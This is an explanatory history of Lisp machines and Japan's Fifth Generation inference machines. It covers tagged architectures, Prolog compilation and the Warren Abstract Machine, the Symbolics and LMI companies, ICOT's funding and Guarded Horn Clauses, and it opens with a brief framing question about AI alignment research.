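# How general-purpose computers overtook Lisp machines and Japan's inference machines, and what that suggests about AI alignment research

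## Why Lisp and Prolog ran slowly on ordinary computers

Lisp machines and inference machines were computers built between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s to run the programming languages of artificial intelligence research. A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with a processor and system software designed for the language Lisp. An inference machine ran logic programs, which consist of rules and facts, in Prolog or a related language. American companies sold Lisp machines through the 1980s, and a Japanese government project began work on inference machines in 1982. By the early 1990s, ordinary mass-produced workstations ran the same programs at least as fast, for much less money. The history offers a comparison for a present-day question in AI alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The question is whether alignment methods developed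 apart from mainstream machine learning will similarly lose out to general methods and larger scale.

The case for special machines rested on a mismatch between these two languages and the processors of the day.

### Lisp: types, tags and garbage collection

AI programs of the 1970s mostly manipulated symbols, such as words, algebraic expressions, logical statements and plans. Fortran and similar languages were good for tables of numbers but poorly suited to structures that change shape while a program runs. Lisp, which John McCarthy designed at MIT in the late 1950s, is built around lists, which can hold anything, including other lists, and which programs create and discard as needed. Lisp also suited people who did not yet know what their program should do, because they could change one function and carry on without rebuilding the rest.

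When a Fortran programmer declares that variables hold integers, the compiler can choose the integer-add instruction before the program runs. Moon, a designer at the Lisp machine company Symbolics, explains in *Symbolics Architecture* (1987) that a Lisp variable has no type of its own. It refers to an object, and the object carries the type. The same line of code may add two integers at one moment and two fractions the next, so the Lisp system has to check their types while the program runs, which makes extra work for the processor. This is called run-time type checking. To make it possible, the system stores a tag with each value, a few extra bits that give the value's type.

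Suppose a Lisp program adds two values that both turn out to be small integers. An ordinary processor has no instruction that deals with tags, so the compiler must spell out the work:

1. Copy the first value and mask off everything except its tag.
2. Compare that tag with the tag for integers, and jump elsewhere if they differ.
3. Copy the second value and mask it in the same way.
4. Compare and, if necessary, jump again.
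5. Strip the tags from both values.
6. Add.
7. Test whether the sum has overflowed the range of small integers, and jump if so.
8. Put an integer tag on the result.

That comes to about ten instructions, only one of which does the addition. Implementers could shorten the list. For example, if the integer tag consists of zeros in the lowest bits, the tagged values can be added as they are, so steps 5 and 8 are unnecessary, but the type tests are still needed.

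On the Symbolics 3600 family the whole list took one instruction and, for small integers, one clock cycle. According to Moon, one unit fetched the two operands while the arithmetic unit computed their 32-bit sum and checked for overflow, on the assumption that both were integers. Separate circuitry compared the tags at the same time. If the assumption held, the machine kept the sum; otherwise control passed to a routine for the rarer cases, which took extra cycles. This design helps only because most additions involve integers, and there was some evidence for that from outside Lisp. In a newsgroup post on tagged-data instructions, Weaver (1991), writing from the chip maker Weitek, reported that programs in Smalltalk, another language with run-time types, spent much of their time on additions and subtractions, most of which had two integer operands.

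Tags also take up space. A memory word on the 3600 had 36 bits, 32 for data and 4 for tags and related codes, and Moon estimated that tags required 10 per cent more main memory and 11 per cent more disk. On an ordinary 32-bit machine, the tag had to fit within the 32 bits, leaving less room for numbers and addresses.

Programmers could avoid this slowdown by leaving out the checks. They could add declarations promising that certain variables would only ever hold integers, or tell the compiler to assume the program was correct. Warren, Pereira and Pereira pointed out in *Prolog* (1977) that the Lisp they were using on a DEC-10 mainframe applied its basic list operations to any object without checking its type, which reduced each operation to what was in effect a single hardware instruction. The resulting program was fast, but a mistake in it could produce a wrong answer with no error message.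 So the claim that Lisp was slow on ordinary hardware applied to Lisp with the checks left in. Moon's argument for special processors is that large experimental programs never reach the point where the checks can safely be switched off.

Memory management was the other reason Lisp ran slowly. Lisp programs create new objects constantly, and the programmer never frees the memory. Instead, a part of the Lisp system called the garbage collector starts from the program's variables, follows every pointer from object to object, and reclaims whatever it has not reached. It has to distinguish a pointer from a number that happens to have the same bits, which is a second use for tags. Tracing takes processor time, and a full pass can take a long time when a program's data has overflowed from main memory onto disk. Symbolics eased the problem with a collector that worked in small steps and concentrated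 on recently created objects, which are the most likely to be garbage.

### Prolog: rules, unification and backtracking

Prolog came after Lisp. A team under Alain Colmerauer at the University of Marseille devised it around 1972 for a system that answered questions in natural language, according to Warren (1979). By the end of the decade people had used it to do algebra, plan the layout of buildings and predict the properties of organic compounds for drug design. David Warren of the University of Edinburgh, the central figure in making Prolog fast, valued it because its programs were short and could be read as statements about the problem.

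A Prolog program is a set of rules, each with a head and, usually, a body. The head holds if everything in the body holds. A rule with no body is a fact. Two rules suffice to join one list to the end of another:

```
append([], L, L).
append([X|L1], L2, [X|L3]) :- append(L1, L2, L3).
```

Capital letters mark variables, `[]` is the empty list, `[X|L1]` is a list with first element X and remainder L1, and `:-` means "if". Under the first rule, joining the empty list to L gives L. Under the second, joining `[X|L1]` to L2 gives a list that starts with X and continues with the result of joining L1 to L2.

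A user runs the program by giving it a goal, such as `append([3,2], [1], R)`, where R is unknown. Prolog looks for the first rule whose head it can make identical to the goal by filling in variables in either one, a process called unification. The first rule does not match because the goal's first argument is not empty. The second matches with X as 3 and L1 as `[2]`, so R becomes a list that starts with 3 and continues with R1, which is still unknown. The rule's body supplies the next goal, `append([2], [1], R1)`. This matches the second rule again, so R1 becomes a list that starts with 2 and continues with R2, and the next goal is `append([], [1], R2)`. That goal matches the first rule, which makes R2 `[1]`, so R is `[3,2,1]`.

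Each of these three rule calls is one logical inference.

The program doesn't specify which arguments are inputs. Given `append(A, B, [3,2,1])`, where A and B are unknown, the same rules produce every way of splitting `[3,2,1]` in two. Both rules match this query. Prolog tries the first, which makes A empty and B the whole list, and saves a copy of the machine's state, called a choice point, so that it can return and try the second. A separate list, called the trail, records which variables have received values since then. If a later goal fails, or the user asks for another answer, Prolog backtracks by using the trail to clear those variables and then trying the second rule.

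All of this takes more work than an ordinary procedure call. For each argument, the system may have to test whether it is an unknown, a constant or a structure, follow references from one variable to another, and then take a structure apart or build a new one. Van Roy's survey *1983–1993* (1993) cites measurements by Evan Tick in which choice points accounted for 45 to 60 per cent of all references to data, even in well-written programs that had only one answer to find.

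### Counting inferences

A Prolog program consists of rule calls, so builders rated their systems in LIPS, logical inferences per second, counting each call as one inference. By convention they timed a small program called naive reverse, which reverses a list by first reversing everything after the first element and then using `append` to put that element at the end. A 30-element list takes 31 calls to the reversing procedure, one for each element and one for the empty list. Adding the elements to the end takes 1 call to `append` for the first, 2 for the second, and so on up to 30, or 465 altogether. The total is 496 inferences, so a system that finishes in a thousandth of a second runs at 496,000 LIPS.

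Van Roy leaves LIPS (logical inferences per second) figures out of his survey because one call can involve far more work than another. Matching a large structure and matching a constant both count as one inference. The usual test, naive reverse, also measures little besides list handling, and everyone tuned for it because everyone quoted it. His own comparisons show how much it can mislead. Quintus Prolog, a commercial system, ran naive reverse on a Sun workstation 33 times as fast as Warren's 1977 system had on its mainframe, but ran a small database query only 8 times as fast. Multiplication and division took up most of the query. The manual of ECLiPSe (2023), a later Prolog system, still supplies the naive reverse program and calls it "infamous".

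### Warren's compiler and the WAM

The first Prolog systems were interpreters, programs that read the rules and acted on them one at a time. Van Roy recalls that the Marseille interpreter took about a second to read in each clause, because its parser was written in Prolog. To speed Prolog up, Warren wrote a compiler that translated it into DEC-10 machine code, and he had it running by 1977.

The compiler turned the head of each rule into instructions for matching it against any goal, which eliminated most of the general matching. A variable has no value when it first occurs in a head, so matching it only requires copying. Only a repeated variable, like the second L in the first `append` rule, may need the full matching procedure. For a structure such as `[X|L1]`, the compiler produced instructions both for taking apart an existing list and for building a new one, and a run-time test chose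 between them. It also indexed the rules by their first argument, so a goal whose first argument was a non-empty list went straight to the second `append` rule and left no choice point.

*Implementing Prolog* (Warren, 1977) reports that compiled Prolog reversed a 30-element list in 53.7 milliseconds, or about 9,200 logical inferences per second (LIPS). The Marseille interpreter took 1,156 milliseconds and compiled Lisp took 34.6. Sorting 50 numbers took 75.0 milliseconds in Prolog and 43.8 in Lisp, but Prolog was 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast on symbolic differentiation. The tests favored each language in one way, since the Lisp system skipped its type checks and the Prolog programs declared which arguments were inputs. Even so, Prolog was running at roughly the speed of Lisp on an ordinary mainframe. This was partly luck, because the DEC-10 could follow a pointer as part of any instruction, which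 suited the way Warren's system stored its structures.

In 1983 Warren, by then at the research institute SRI in California, published a second design, which others named the Warren Abstract Machine, or WAM. It is an instruction set for an imaginary processor. A compiler translates Prolog into these instructions, and the implementer then decides how a real computer should carry them out. Van Roy sorts the instructions into families:

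| Family | Job |
|---|---|
| put | Load the arguments of a goal into registers, the processor's fast internal storage, just before the call |
| get | Match the arguments in the registers against the head of a rule |
| unify | Match, or create, the parts inside a list or other structure |
| call, execute, proceed, allocate, deallocate | Call a procedure, jump to one, return from it, and set up or remove its working storage |
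| switch | Jump to the rules that could match, judging by the first argument |
| try, retry, trust | Create a choice point, move it on to the next rule, or remove it before the last one |

Two more instructions save memory by moving a variable out of working storage that is about to be discarded. Compiled this way, `append` begins with a switch on its first argument. For a non-empty list, a get and two unify instructions pick up the first element and the remainder. Another get and two more unify instructions build the start of the answer. An execute instruction then jumps back to the beginning, so the recursive rule runs as a loop.

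The Warren Abstract Machine for Prolog has few instructions, but each can involve several steps. A single get instruction may follow a chain of references, branch on a tag, record a value on the trail, and set a flag that determines how the next unify instructions behave. An ordinary processor needed a series of its own instructions to carry out each one.

Many processors of the time already worked in layers like this. They carried out a complicated machine instruction by running a short internal program of simpler steps, called microcode. Writing new microcode could give a machine new instructions, and Van Roy notes that jumps inside microcode often took no time, which suited the constant branching of unification. *An Abstract Prolog Instruction Set* (Warren, 1983) lists microcode as one way to implement the design, along with ordinary software and "a specially designed Prolog processor".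 A competing approach to processor design, RISC (reduced instruction set computer), was taking shape in research groups at about the same time. A RISC processor has a small set of simple instructions, most of which finish in one clock cycle, and relies on the compiler to combine them well.

Around 1980, people who worked on symbolic languages saw microcode and custom circuitry as the natural way forward. According to Van Roy, so-called general-purpose processors were tuned for arithmetic and for languages like Fortran. Moon complained that they did not check types in parallel, hindered fast function calls, and devoted a lot of circuitry to ways of indexing into arrays that Lisp hardly used. Designers could rely on compilers to make up the difference or build processors that fitted the languages. MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had chosen to build processors as early as 1974, in work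 that led to the Symbolics 3600, and Japan's Fifth Generation project made the same choice for logic programming in 1982.

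## The Lisp machines and the companies that sold them, 1974–1986

The first Lisp machines grew out of dissatisfaction with the DEC PDP-10 that researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had to share. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb describes fifteen people sharing a machine with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. Weinreb worked on the Lisp machine project and later helped found Symbolics.

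The PDP-10 had 18-bit addresses, so a program could reach at most 262,144 words of memory. Lisp packed both halves of a list cell into one 36-bit word, which saved memory but left no room for longer addresses. Knight (1979) explains in his MIT thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*, that wider addresses would have required two words for every cell and drastic changes to the interpreter and compiler. Large programs were already running out of space, including MACSYMA, which did symbolic algebra, and LUNAR, which answered questions in English from a database.

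Time-sharing made things worse. It relies on most users being idle most of the time, so that the computer can move an idle user's program out to disk and fetch it back when that user types. Lisp programmers ran big programs that responded to every keystroke, and the disk was too slow to move them in and out that often.

### CONS and CADR

In the summer of 1974 Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway set out to build a computer that one person would have to himself while logged in. They drew on the Alto, a single-user computer at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, but they disliked having a noisy machine in the office, so they planned to keep the processors in a machine room and put only a screen, keyboard and mouse on each desk. A video switch would connect each desk to whichever processor was free.

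They named their first two machines after Lisp operations: `cons` builds a list cell and `cadr` fetches the second element of a list. *LISP Machine Progress Report* (Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues, 1977) calls CONS "a very unspecialized machine" and says that this made it faster, cheaper and easier to debug. It handled 32-bit words, had circuits for extracting and inserting groups of bits, and kept the top of the stack in a small fast memory. (The stack holds the arguments and local variables of the functions a program is in the middle of running.) Nearly everything specific to Lisp was in the microcode, which the group could rewrite. Its successor was similar. *CADR* (Knight, Moon and colleagues, 1979) describes a general-purpose processor, and in his thesis Knight tests it partly by having it imitate the Nova, a commercial minicomputer.

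The group had a bare CONS processor by about 1975, wrote the software on a PDP-10 that simulated it, and gave it memory, a disk and a terminal early in 1977. By that August it ran almost all of MIT's existing Lisp, though it had no garbage collector yet. LUNAR ran about three times as fast as it did in MIT's Lisp on a KA-10, the earliest PDP-10 processor, and MACSYMA ran at the same speed on both machines. Users would have noticed a bigger improvement than these figures suggest, because the Lisp machine times were elapsed time, while the PDP-10 times left out paging and the wait for other users. The Lisp machine could also hold both programs at once, though neither fitted whole into a PDP-10's address space.

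CADR, the second version, used about 1,000 chips and had a cycle time of about 180 nanoseconds. Its instructions were compact, which reduced traffic to and from the disk. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues that draws on interviews with the founders, reproduces an example from Knight's thesis in which a function that computes factorials takes 160 bits on CADR and 576 on the PDP-10. By December 1978 four machines were running and six more were under construction.

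Bawden and colleagues thought a commercial Lisp machine, which would serve one person, would cost about $80,000. That was not much more per person than the laboratory's time-shared computer, which Moon told Graylin and colleagues had cost something like a million dollars, or about $67,000 for each of Weinreb's fifteen users.

### One laboratory, two companies

By 1980 other laboratories wanted Lisp machines, but MIT was not in the business of manufacturing them. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, reports that Xerox, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had all asked for machines, and that fifteen to twenty people at MIT were already spending most of their time on the project.

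The group disagreed about what sort of company to form. According to Weinreb, Greenblatt wanted to run it himself and take no outside investment, while the others doubted that he could manage a company or that a hardware maker could do without capital. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI). Most of the others joined Symbolics, under Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the laboratory, has long accused Symbolics of gutting it. Weinreb replies that the company took four full-time people and one part-timer. Phillips writes that fourteen laboratory programmers joined, but Weinreb names twenty founders and says where each came from, so his count is probably more accurate, even though he was involved in the quarrel.

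Both companies held licences from MIT and began by selling CADRs. Symbolics repackaged the design as the LM-2 in 1981. By Phillips's account, LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Because it built every one by hand, it had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Greenblatt planned to finance growth out of sales, but LMI turned to investors in 1983 and had raised a total of $40 million by late 1985, compared with sales of $10 million in 1984.

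Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, but grew tired of its manufacturing problems, licensed its design and brought out a competing Lisp machine, the Explorer, in 1984. Xerox developed its machines from its own research and sold them at the cheap end of the market.

### Inside the Symbolics 3600

Symbolics began designing a new machine, the 3600, on the company's first day. It planned to ship the 3600 in July 1982 but still had nothing to deliver that November. According to Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics*, the company built the processor from stock logic chips. It arranged them in a new way, with dedicated circuits for work that CADR had done in microcode. Moon, who presented the architecture at a conference in 1985, gives the details in his 1987 article.

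Everything starts from the layout of a 36-bit word in memory, which took one of two forms:

```
small integer or       | list code 2 | tag 2 | value 32              |
ordinary fraction

anything else          | list code 2 | tag 2 | more tag 4 | address 28 |
```

A small integer or single-precision fraction needed all 32 bits for its value, so its tag was only two bits long. For a list, a symbol or an array, the word held the object's 28-bit address, which left four more bits for the tag. A 28-bit address could reach 268 million words, about a thousand times as many as a PDP-10 program could. Some tags marked words that held no ordinary value. For example, a variable that the program had not yet set contained a marker pointing to the variable's name, so any attempt to use it stopped the program with a message naming the variable.

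Instructions were 17 bits long, two to a word, and most of them worked on the stack. Adding the local variables `a` and `b` took two instructions. The first copied `a` to the top of the stack, and the second, an Add that contained the position of `b`, replaced that copy with the sum. The processor kept the top part of the stack in a fast memory of 1,024 words that could supply two operands and accept one result in every cycle. It checked the operands' tags and decoded the next instruction while it did the addition. If the operands had different types, microcode converted them to a common type. A function written in Lisp handled the rarest kinds of number. The compiler could therefore use the same Add instruction for every type of number.

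Function calls mattered as much as arithmetic, because Lisp programs consist of many small functions. A call on the 3600 went as follows:

1. The calling function pushed the arguments onto the stack.
2. A Call instruction gave the function to run, the number of arguments, and what to do with the result.
3. The processor added a five-word record of where the caller had got to and which function was now running.
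4. The first instruction of the new function stated how many arguments it accepted. The processor compared that with the number supplied, reported an error if they did not fit, filled in defaults for any optional arguments, and copied the arguments to a fixed place in the new function's part of the stack.
5. At the end, a Return instruction removed all of this, put the result on top of the stack and resumed the caller.

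For a function with one argument, the whole sequence took fewer than twenty cycles, or under four microseconds on the 3640, a compact model of 1984. Moon devoted so much to making calls fast because he expected programmers who found them slow to write long, tangled functions to avoid them. A call also looked up the function through a memory cell that held its current definition, so when a programmer replaced a function, its callers used the new version from then on.

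The two-bit list code saved memory. A list cell normally takes two words, one for the element and one for the address of the rest of the list. If the cells lie next to each other in memory, the addresses are redundant, and the code can record that the rest of the list begins in the next word, or that there is no more. A list of two elements then takes two words instead of four. If a program changes the tail of a compact list, the list has no room for the new address. The MIT group had already dealt with this on CONS, which made a full two-word cell elsewhere and left a forwarding pointer in the old location to redirect later references.

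Forwarding pointers also helped garbage collection. Moon explains in *Garbage collection in a large LISP system* that the 3600's collector copied live objects to a new area a few at a time. This works only if the running program never picks up the old address of an object that is due to move, so in the MIT design of 1977 a memory reference triggered the copying when necessary. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions to check whether copying is necessary. The 3600 ran this check alongside the program, and in its technical summary Symbolics (1985) lists garbage collection among the tasks that the hardware carried out concurrently with each instruction. Symbolics also credits the collector for short-lived objects, which arrived around 1984, with reducing disk traffic. Noftsker told Graylin and colleagues that programs ran faster with the collector on than with it off. Copying brings scattered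 objects together, which makes his claim plausible for programs too big for main memory, but he gave no measurements.

### The programming environment and the processor

People who had used a Lisp machine mostly remembered the software. The operating system, editor, compiler, window system and mail program were all written in Lisp, about half a million lines by 1985, and Symbolics supplied much of the source code. There was no boundary between the system and the user's program, so a programmer who disliked how the editor behaved could read the function responsible, change it and carry on working.

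The difference was clearest in debugging. A program on a 3600 stopped at a mistake with its state intact, where an unchecked Lisp program might have run on to a wrong answer. The debugger used the five-word records on the stack to list the functions in progress, with the names and values of their arguments. The programmer could correct one function, compile only that, and let the program continue. The programmer worked on a high-resolution screen with windows, a mouse and a manual with clickable links, at a time when most people used terminals that showed a few lines of text.

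Much of this did not depend on tags. Moon himself says that the arguments for giving each user a computer apply to every single-user machine, even PCs. Any processor with a good screen and enough memory can run windows, an editor and a linked manual. Weinreb adds that Symbolics had an excellent environment for Fortran, C and Ada, though the company hardly advertised it. The special circuits let the checks and the debugging records stay on without slowing the program, which was Moon's case for building the circuits.

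Moon compared the speed of three machines with cycle times of about 200 nanoseconds: the 3640, DEC's VAX 11/780 minicomputer, and a Motorola 68020 microprocessor at 10 megahertz. On Boyer, a standard Lisp benchmark, the 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as the 68020 and either 1.75 or 3.9 times as fast as the VAX, depending on which Lisp system the VAX used. The 3640 ran with full checking, while the others had their checks off. On a Fortran benchmark, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. Moon warned readers not to take such numbers very seriously.

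On the same VAX, one Lisp system could be more than twice as fast as another. That difference was as large as the 3640's lead over the 68020, so better compilers had a lot of room to close the gap. Moon had also multiplied the 68020's time by 1.6 to make the cycle times equal. This is fair for comparing architectures, but the 68020 ran at 16 megahertz, and a buyer would have seen the 3640 lead by only about 1.3 to 1. Symbolics had faster models too. The 3640 lost about 35 per cent of its speed waiting for instructions, and the 3675 almost none. Moon expected ordinary processors to stay a couple of years ahead in cycle time and price because they had the larger market.

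There is nothing comparable for the programming environment. Noftsker, the head of Symbolics, claimed that a programmer was ten times as productive on one of its machines as on the alternatives, but no experiment supported the figure. Graylin and colleagues note that users first had to learn a large new set of commands. The best evidence is probably the loyalty of the people who used the machines. Some twenty years after leaving Symbolics, Weinreb was working on a large airline reservation system in Lisp and still wished he had one.

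### The market at its peak

Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. In 1985 Xerox was asking $9,995 for its 1185 and $15,865 for its 1186. That year Texas Instruments won a three-year contract to supply Sperry, a computer maker, with $42 million worth of Explorers. According to Phillips, the whole market for Lisp hardware was then $85 million a year.

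For 1986 she gives a much larger total of $200 million, which she takes from a trade magazine. If both totals are right, the market more than doubled in a year. The magazine's market shares imply these sales:

| Company | Machines | Share, 1986 | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 3600 family | 58% | $116 million |
| Lisp Machines, Inc. | Lambda | 13% | $26 million |
| Texas Instruments | Explorer | 12% | $24 million |
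| Xerox | 1185, 1186 | 9% | $18 million |
| Others | | 8% | $16 million |

The figure for Symbolics agrees well with the company's own revenue, which Graylin and colleagues put at $101.6 million from products and $12.6 million from services in fiscal 1986, its best year. Symbolics said that it had installed more than 1,500 systems by the autumn of 1985 and employed over 650 people. Graylin and colleagues also quote an industry newsletter's estimate that about 7,000 Lisp machines from all makers were in use worldwide by 1988. That was a respectable business, but the cost of designing a processor had to be spread over very few computers.

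Most of the machines went to people in universities and company research laboratories who wrote software on them. Other companies bought them out of interest in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. One expert system that ran on Symbolics machines, Authorizer's Assistant, helped American Express staff spot fraudulent card use. Symbolics also sold to animators and chip designers. Weinreb says Symbolics always knew that real growth would have to come from customers who bought the machine only to run someone else's program. For that, it needed software firms to write products for its computers, but only one, the design-software company ICAD, ever sold a product that ran only on them.

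### Defence money

American defence research funded part of the invention of Lisp machines and later part of the demand for them. The MIT memos on CONS and CADR both acknowledge support for the laboratory from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later DARPA. According to Phillips, the agency was cutting back on AI in the late 1970s, which is one reason researchers turned to industry.

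Once the companies existed, government money reached them through their customers. Noftsker told Graylin and colleagues that many Symbolics machines went to researchers working under the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence program known as Star Wars, which wanted expert systems. Weinreb thinks Noftsker named the wrong program. He says many buyers had DARPA grants, and that the account in Graylin and colleagues' student paper is correct if one reads "DARPA" wherever it has "Star Wars". Neither man said what share of the machines went to these buyers. By both accounts, Symbolics depended more on government research budgets than its commercial customer list would suggest. Graylin and colleagues argue that the market was forgiving because officials did not insist on cost-effective results.

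Worry about Japan helped sustain AI funding. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two AI companies, published *The Fifth Generation* with Pamela McCorduck in 1983 to alarm Americans about the Japanese project of that name. Phillips credits the book with steering funds into AI research and says many American AI companies saw the project as a serious competitor.

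## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its inference machines, 1979–1992

Japan's special machines for symbolic programs came out of a government plan. In the mid-1970s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center to look into a computer that would depart from all existing designs. From 1979 to 1981 a committee from universities, government laboratories and industry worked out what it should be. The industry counted vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated circuits as four generations of computer, so the committee called its machine the fifth.

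*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) summarizes for American readers a history of the project by Koichi Furukawa, one of its researchers. Earlier national projects had helped Japanese manufacturers catch up with foreign ones. Officials wanted this one to produce original research that other countries could use, and they accepted that it might fail. The planning committee had about a hundred members and met more than a hundred times. It considered supercomputers, fast workstations and database machines before choosing computers that reason from stored knowledge.

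### The plan, the institute and the money

MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers at a conference in October 1981. The new computer would store knowledge as facts and rules, draw conclusions from them, and spread the work over many processors. A logic programming language would form the boundary between hardware and software, as machine code does in an ordinary computer. The goal after ten years was a prototype with about 1,000 processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS (logical inferences, or rule calls, per second).

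| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | about ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | about ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–1992 | Complete prototype | about ¥25 billion |

The final stage was planned to last three years, but partway through the planners added a fourth for evaluation and improvements, so the project ran for eleven years. MITI paid for all of it, but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, three to four times Symbolics's revenue in its best year. The true cost was probably higher, because the manufacturers that built the machines seem to have absorbed some of the expense.

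The ministry and the companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi of the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, who had conceived the project, staffed the institute with about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, whom the leading computer companies lent for three years at a time. According to Michard, who reviewed the project's closing conference, ICOT had about 200 researchers by 1992, including foreign visitors.

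The plan caused alarm abroad out of proportion to ICOT's size. John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, complained in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) of "apocalyptic language" that suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programs, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he doubted that ten years would be enough to make intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers, because parts of that goal, such as common sense, required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

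### Why a logic language came first

ICOT started designing its computers for artificial intelligence from a programming language, which it planned to revise whenever the hardware engineers or the application programmers ran into trouble. Ringwood's *Metalogic machines* defends this approach over starting from the hardware or the applications, though he admits that he is arguing with a great deal of hindsight. He argues that engineers who start from hardware may build clever circuits that nobody can program well. As an example, he cites Ungar and Patterson, who had worked on a processor for the language Smalltalk and found that each clever feature made some operation much faster but none significantly improved overall speed. Engineers who start from applications, he argues, may end up with a machine that can only analyse images or recognize speech.

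Logic programming suited that position partly because a logic program specifies little about the order in which work is done. Prolog works through rules and goals in a fixed order, but that order was chosen for a single processor. In principle, a parallel machine could try different rules on different processors, or work on several goals at once. Such a machine could also avoid a weakness of conventional computers, in which all data passes between processor and memory through one channel.

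In *Research and development on knowledge base systems at ICOT*, Itoh describes logic as a possible unifying principle for processor design, programming and databases, with a further role in linguistics and AI. Logic applies directly to databases, since a row in a table of fathers and children has the same form as a Prolog fact. ICOT's first database machine, Delta, had four special units for sorting and matching rows. A local network connected it to the inference machine, and sending commands and replies over that narrow link slowed the whole system down. By 1992 ICOT's main database system, Kappa-P, was a program running on the parallel inference machines.

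William Dally, a computer architect at MIT, toured Japanese laboratories after the project's 1988 conference and published his impressions in ONR Far East's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989). He called the choice of a logic language an "artificially imposed constraint" that had led ICOT to narrow, special-purpose solutions. He thought its engineers were very good at building machines but applied existing ideas, and he found few new answers to the general problems of parallel computing, such as how to divide a program among processors or make them communicate quickly.

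### From Prolog to Guarded Horn Clauses

ICOT began with Prolog but gave it up as the language for its parallel machines. According to Furukawa, the problem was that Prolog lacked concurrency, meaning activities that run at the same time and exchange data. An operating system consists of such activities, and it has to keep responding to requests from users and devices without ever arriving at a final answer. Backtracking was also a problem, because if one processor undoes a step, any processor that has already used the result must undo its own work too.

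Researchers elsewhere had already designed logic languages without backtracking, among them Keith Clark and Steve Gregory's Relational Language and Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT produced a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, or GHC. (A Horn clause is a rule with a single conclusion, the kind that Prolog uses.) Ueda (1986), in *Introduction to Guarded Horn Clauses*, begins with the joining of two lists. With the variable names used earlier for the Prolog version, his program is:

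```
append([X|L1], L2, R) :- true | R = [X|R1], append(L1, L2, R1).
append([],     L2, R) :- true | R = L2.
```

The vertical bar is new. Everything to the left of it, including the head of the rule, is the guard, and everything to the right is the body. Here `true` means that the guard contains no condition beyond matching the head. Two restrictions govern how a goal uses these rules:

- A guard may inspect the goal's arguments but may not fill in any of the goal's variables. If a match would require that, the rule has to wait.
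- Once a guard has succeeded, the goal commits to that rule and never considers the others. Only then may the body fill in variables.

Suppose a program starts two goals together, `append(U, [1], R)` and `U = [3,2]`. The `append` goal cannot use either rule yet, because U has no value and matching it with `[X|L1]` or `[]` would give it one. So the goal waits. When the other goal sets U to `[3,2]`, the guard of the rule for non-empty lists succeeds and the `append` goal commits to that rule. The remaining steps match those of the Prolog version, and R becomes `[3,2,1]` after three commitments.

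The two goals communicated through the variable U, so the programmer did not have to write instructions to send or receive data. `append` waited until U had a value. A third goal that needed R could have started work as soon as the 3 appeared, before the rest of the list existed. Ueda treats long-lived goals of this kind as processes, and he treats a list as a stream when one process fills it in while another reads it. One of his examples generates prime numbers by passing a stream of integers through a chain of filters, adding a new filter for each prime it finds.

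Guards can also contain tests. These rules from Ueda's sorting program divide a list into elements no bigger than A, which go into S, and larger ones, which go into L:

```
part([X|Xs], A, S, L) :- A <  X | L = [X|L1], part(Xs, A, S, L1).
part([X|Xs], A, S, L) :- A >= X | S = [X|S1], part(Xs, A, S1, L).
part([],     A, S, L) :- true   | S = [], L = [].
```

For the goal `part([5,1,4], 3, S, L)`, the first element is 5. The test `A < X` holds, so the goal commits to the rule that puts 5 into L. For the next element, 1, only `A >= X` holds, so 1 goes into S. The result is S = `[1]` and L = `[5,4]`. If a value were missing, the test would wait for it. The system may check the rules in any order, so each rule has to state its own condition in full. If two conditions hold, the system can pick either rule. The sorting program sorts S and L in parallel, and both sorts can begin before `part` has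 finished.

GHC gave up Prolog's automatic search, which left much of the inference to the programmer or the compiler. In Prolog, the query `append(A, B, [3,2,1])` returns every split of the list. The GHC version waits forever, because nothing will ever fill in A. Ueda showed how to rewrite the rules so that they accept the query, but they then return only one split, which the commitment mechanism picks arbitrarily. To get every split, a programmer has to write a different program that collects them in a list. Ueda pointed out that a compiler could translate Prolog programs for exhaustive search into GHC automatically, and concluded that GHC was a lower-level language than Prolog.

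Memory management suffered as well. When Prolog backtracks, it can discard at once everything created since the last choice point. Manuel Hermenegildo, a specialist in implementing Prolog at the University of Texas, visited ICOT in August and September 1988. In *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT*, he suggested that garbage collection might be an intrinsic weakness of the new language for this reason. ICOT had devised ways to reclaim memory a little at a time, but he suspected that they would be no faster overall than ordinary collection. He also argued that a language at a lower level than Prolog should not run more slowly than Prolog.

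ICOT based its kernel language, KL1, on a "flat" form of GHC, in which guards contain only built-in tests, and added the operations that an operating system needs. Once KL1 was fixed, hardware engineers and programmers could work separately to the same definition. Furukawa considered GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success.

### The PSI workstations

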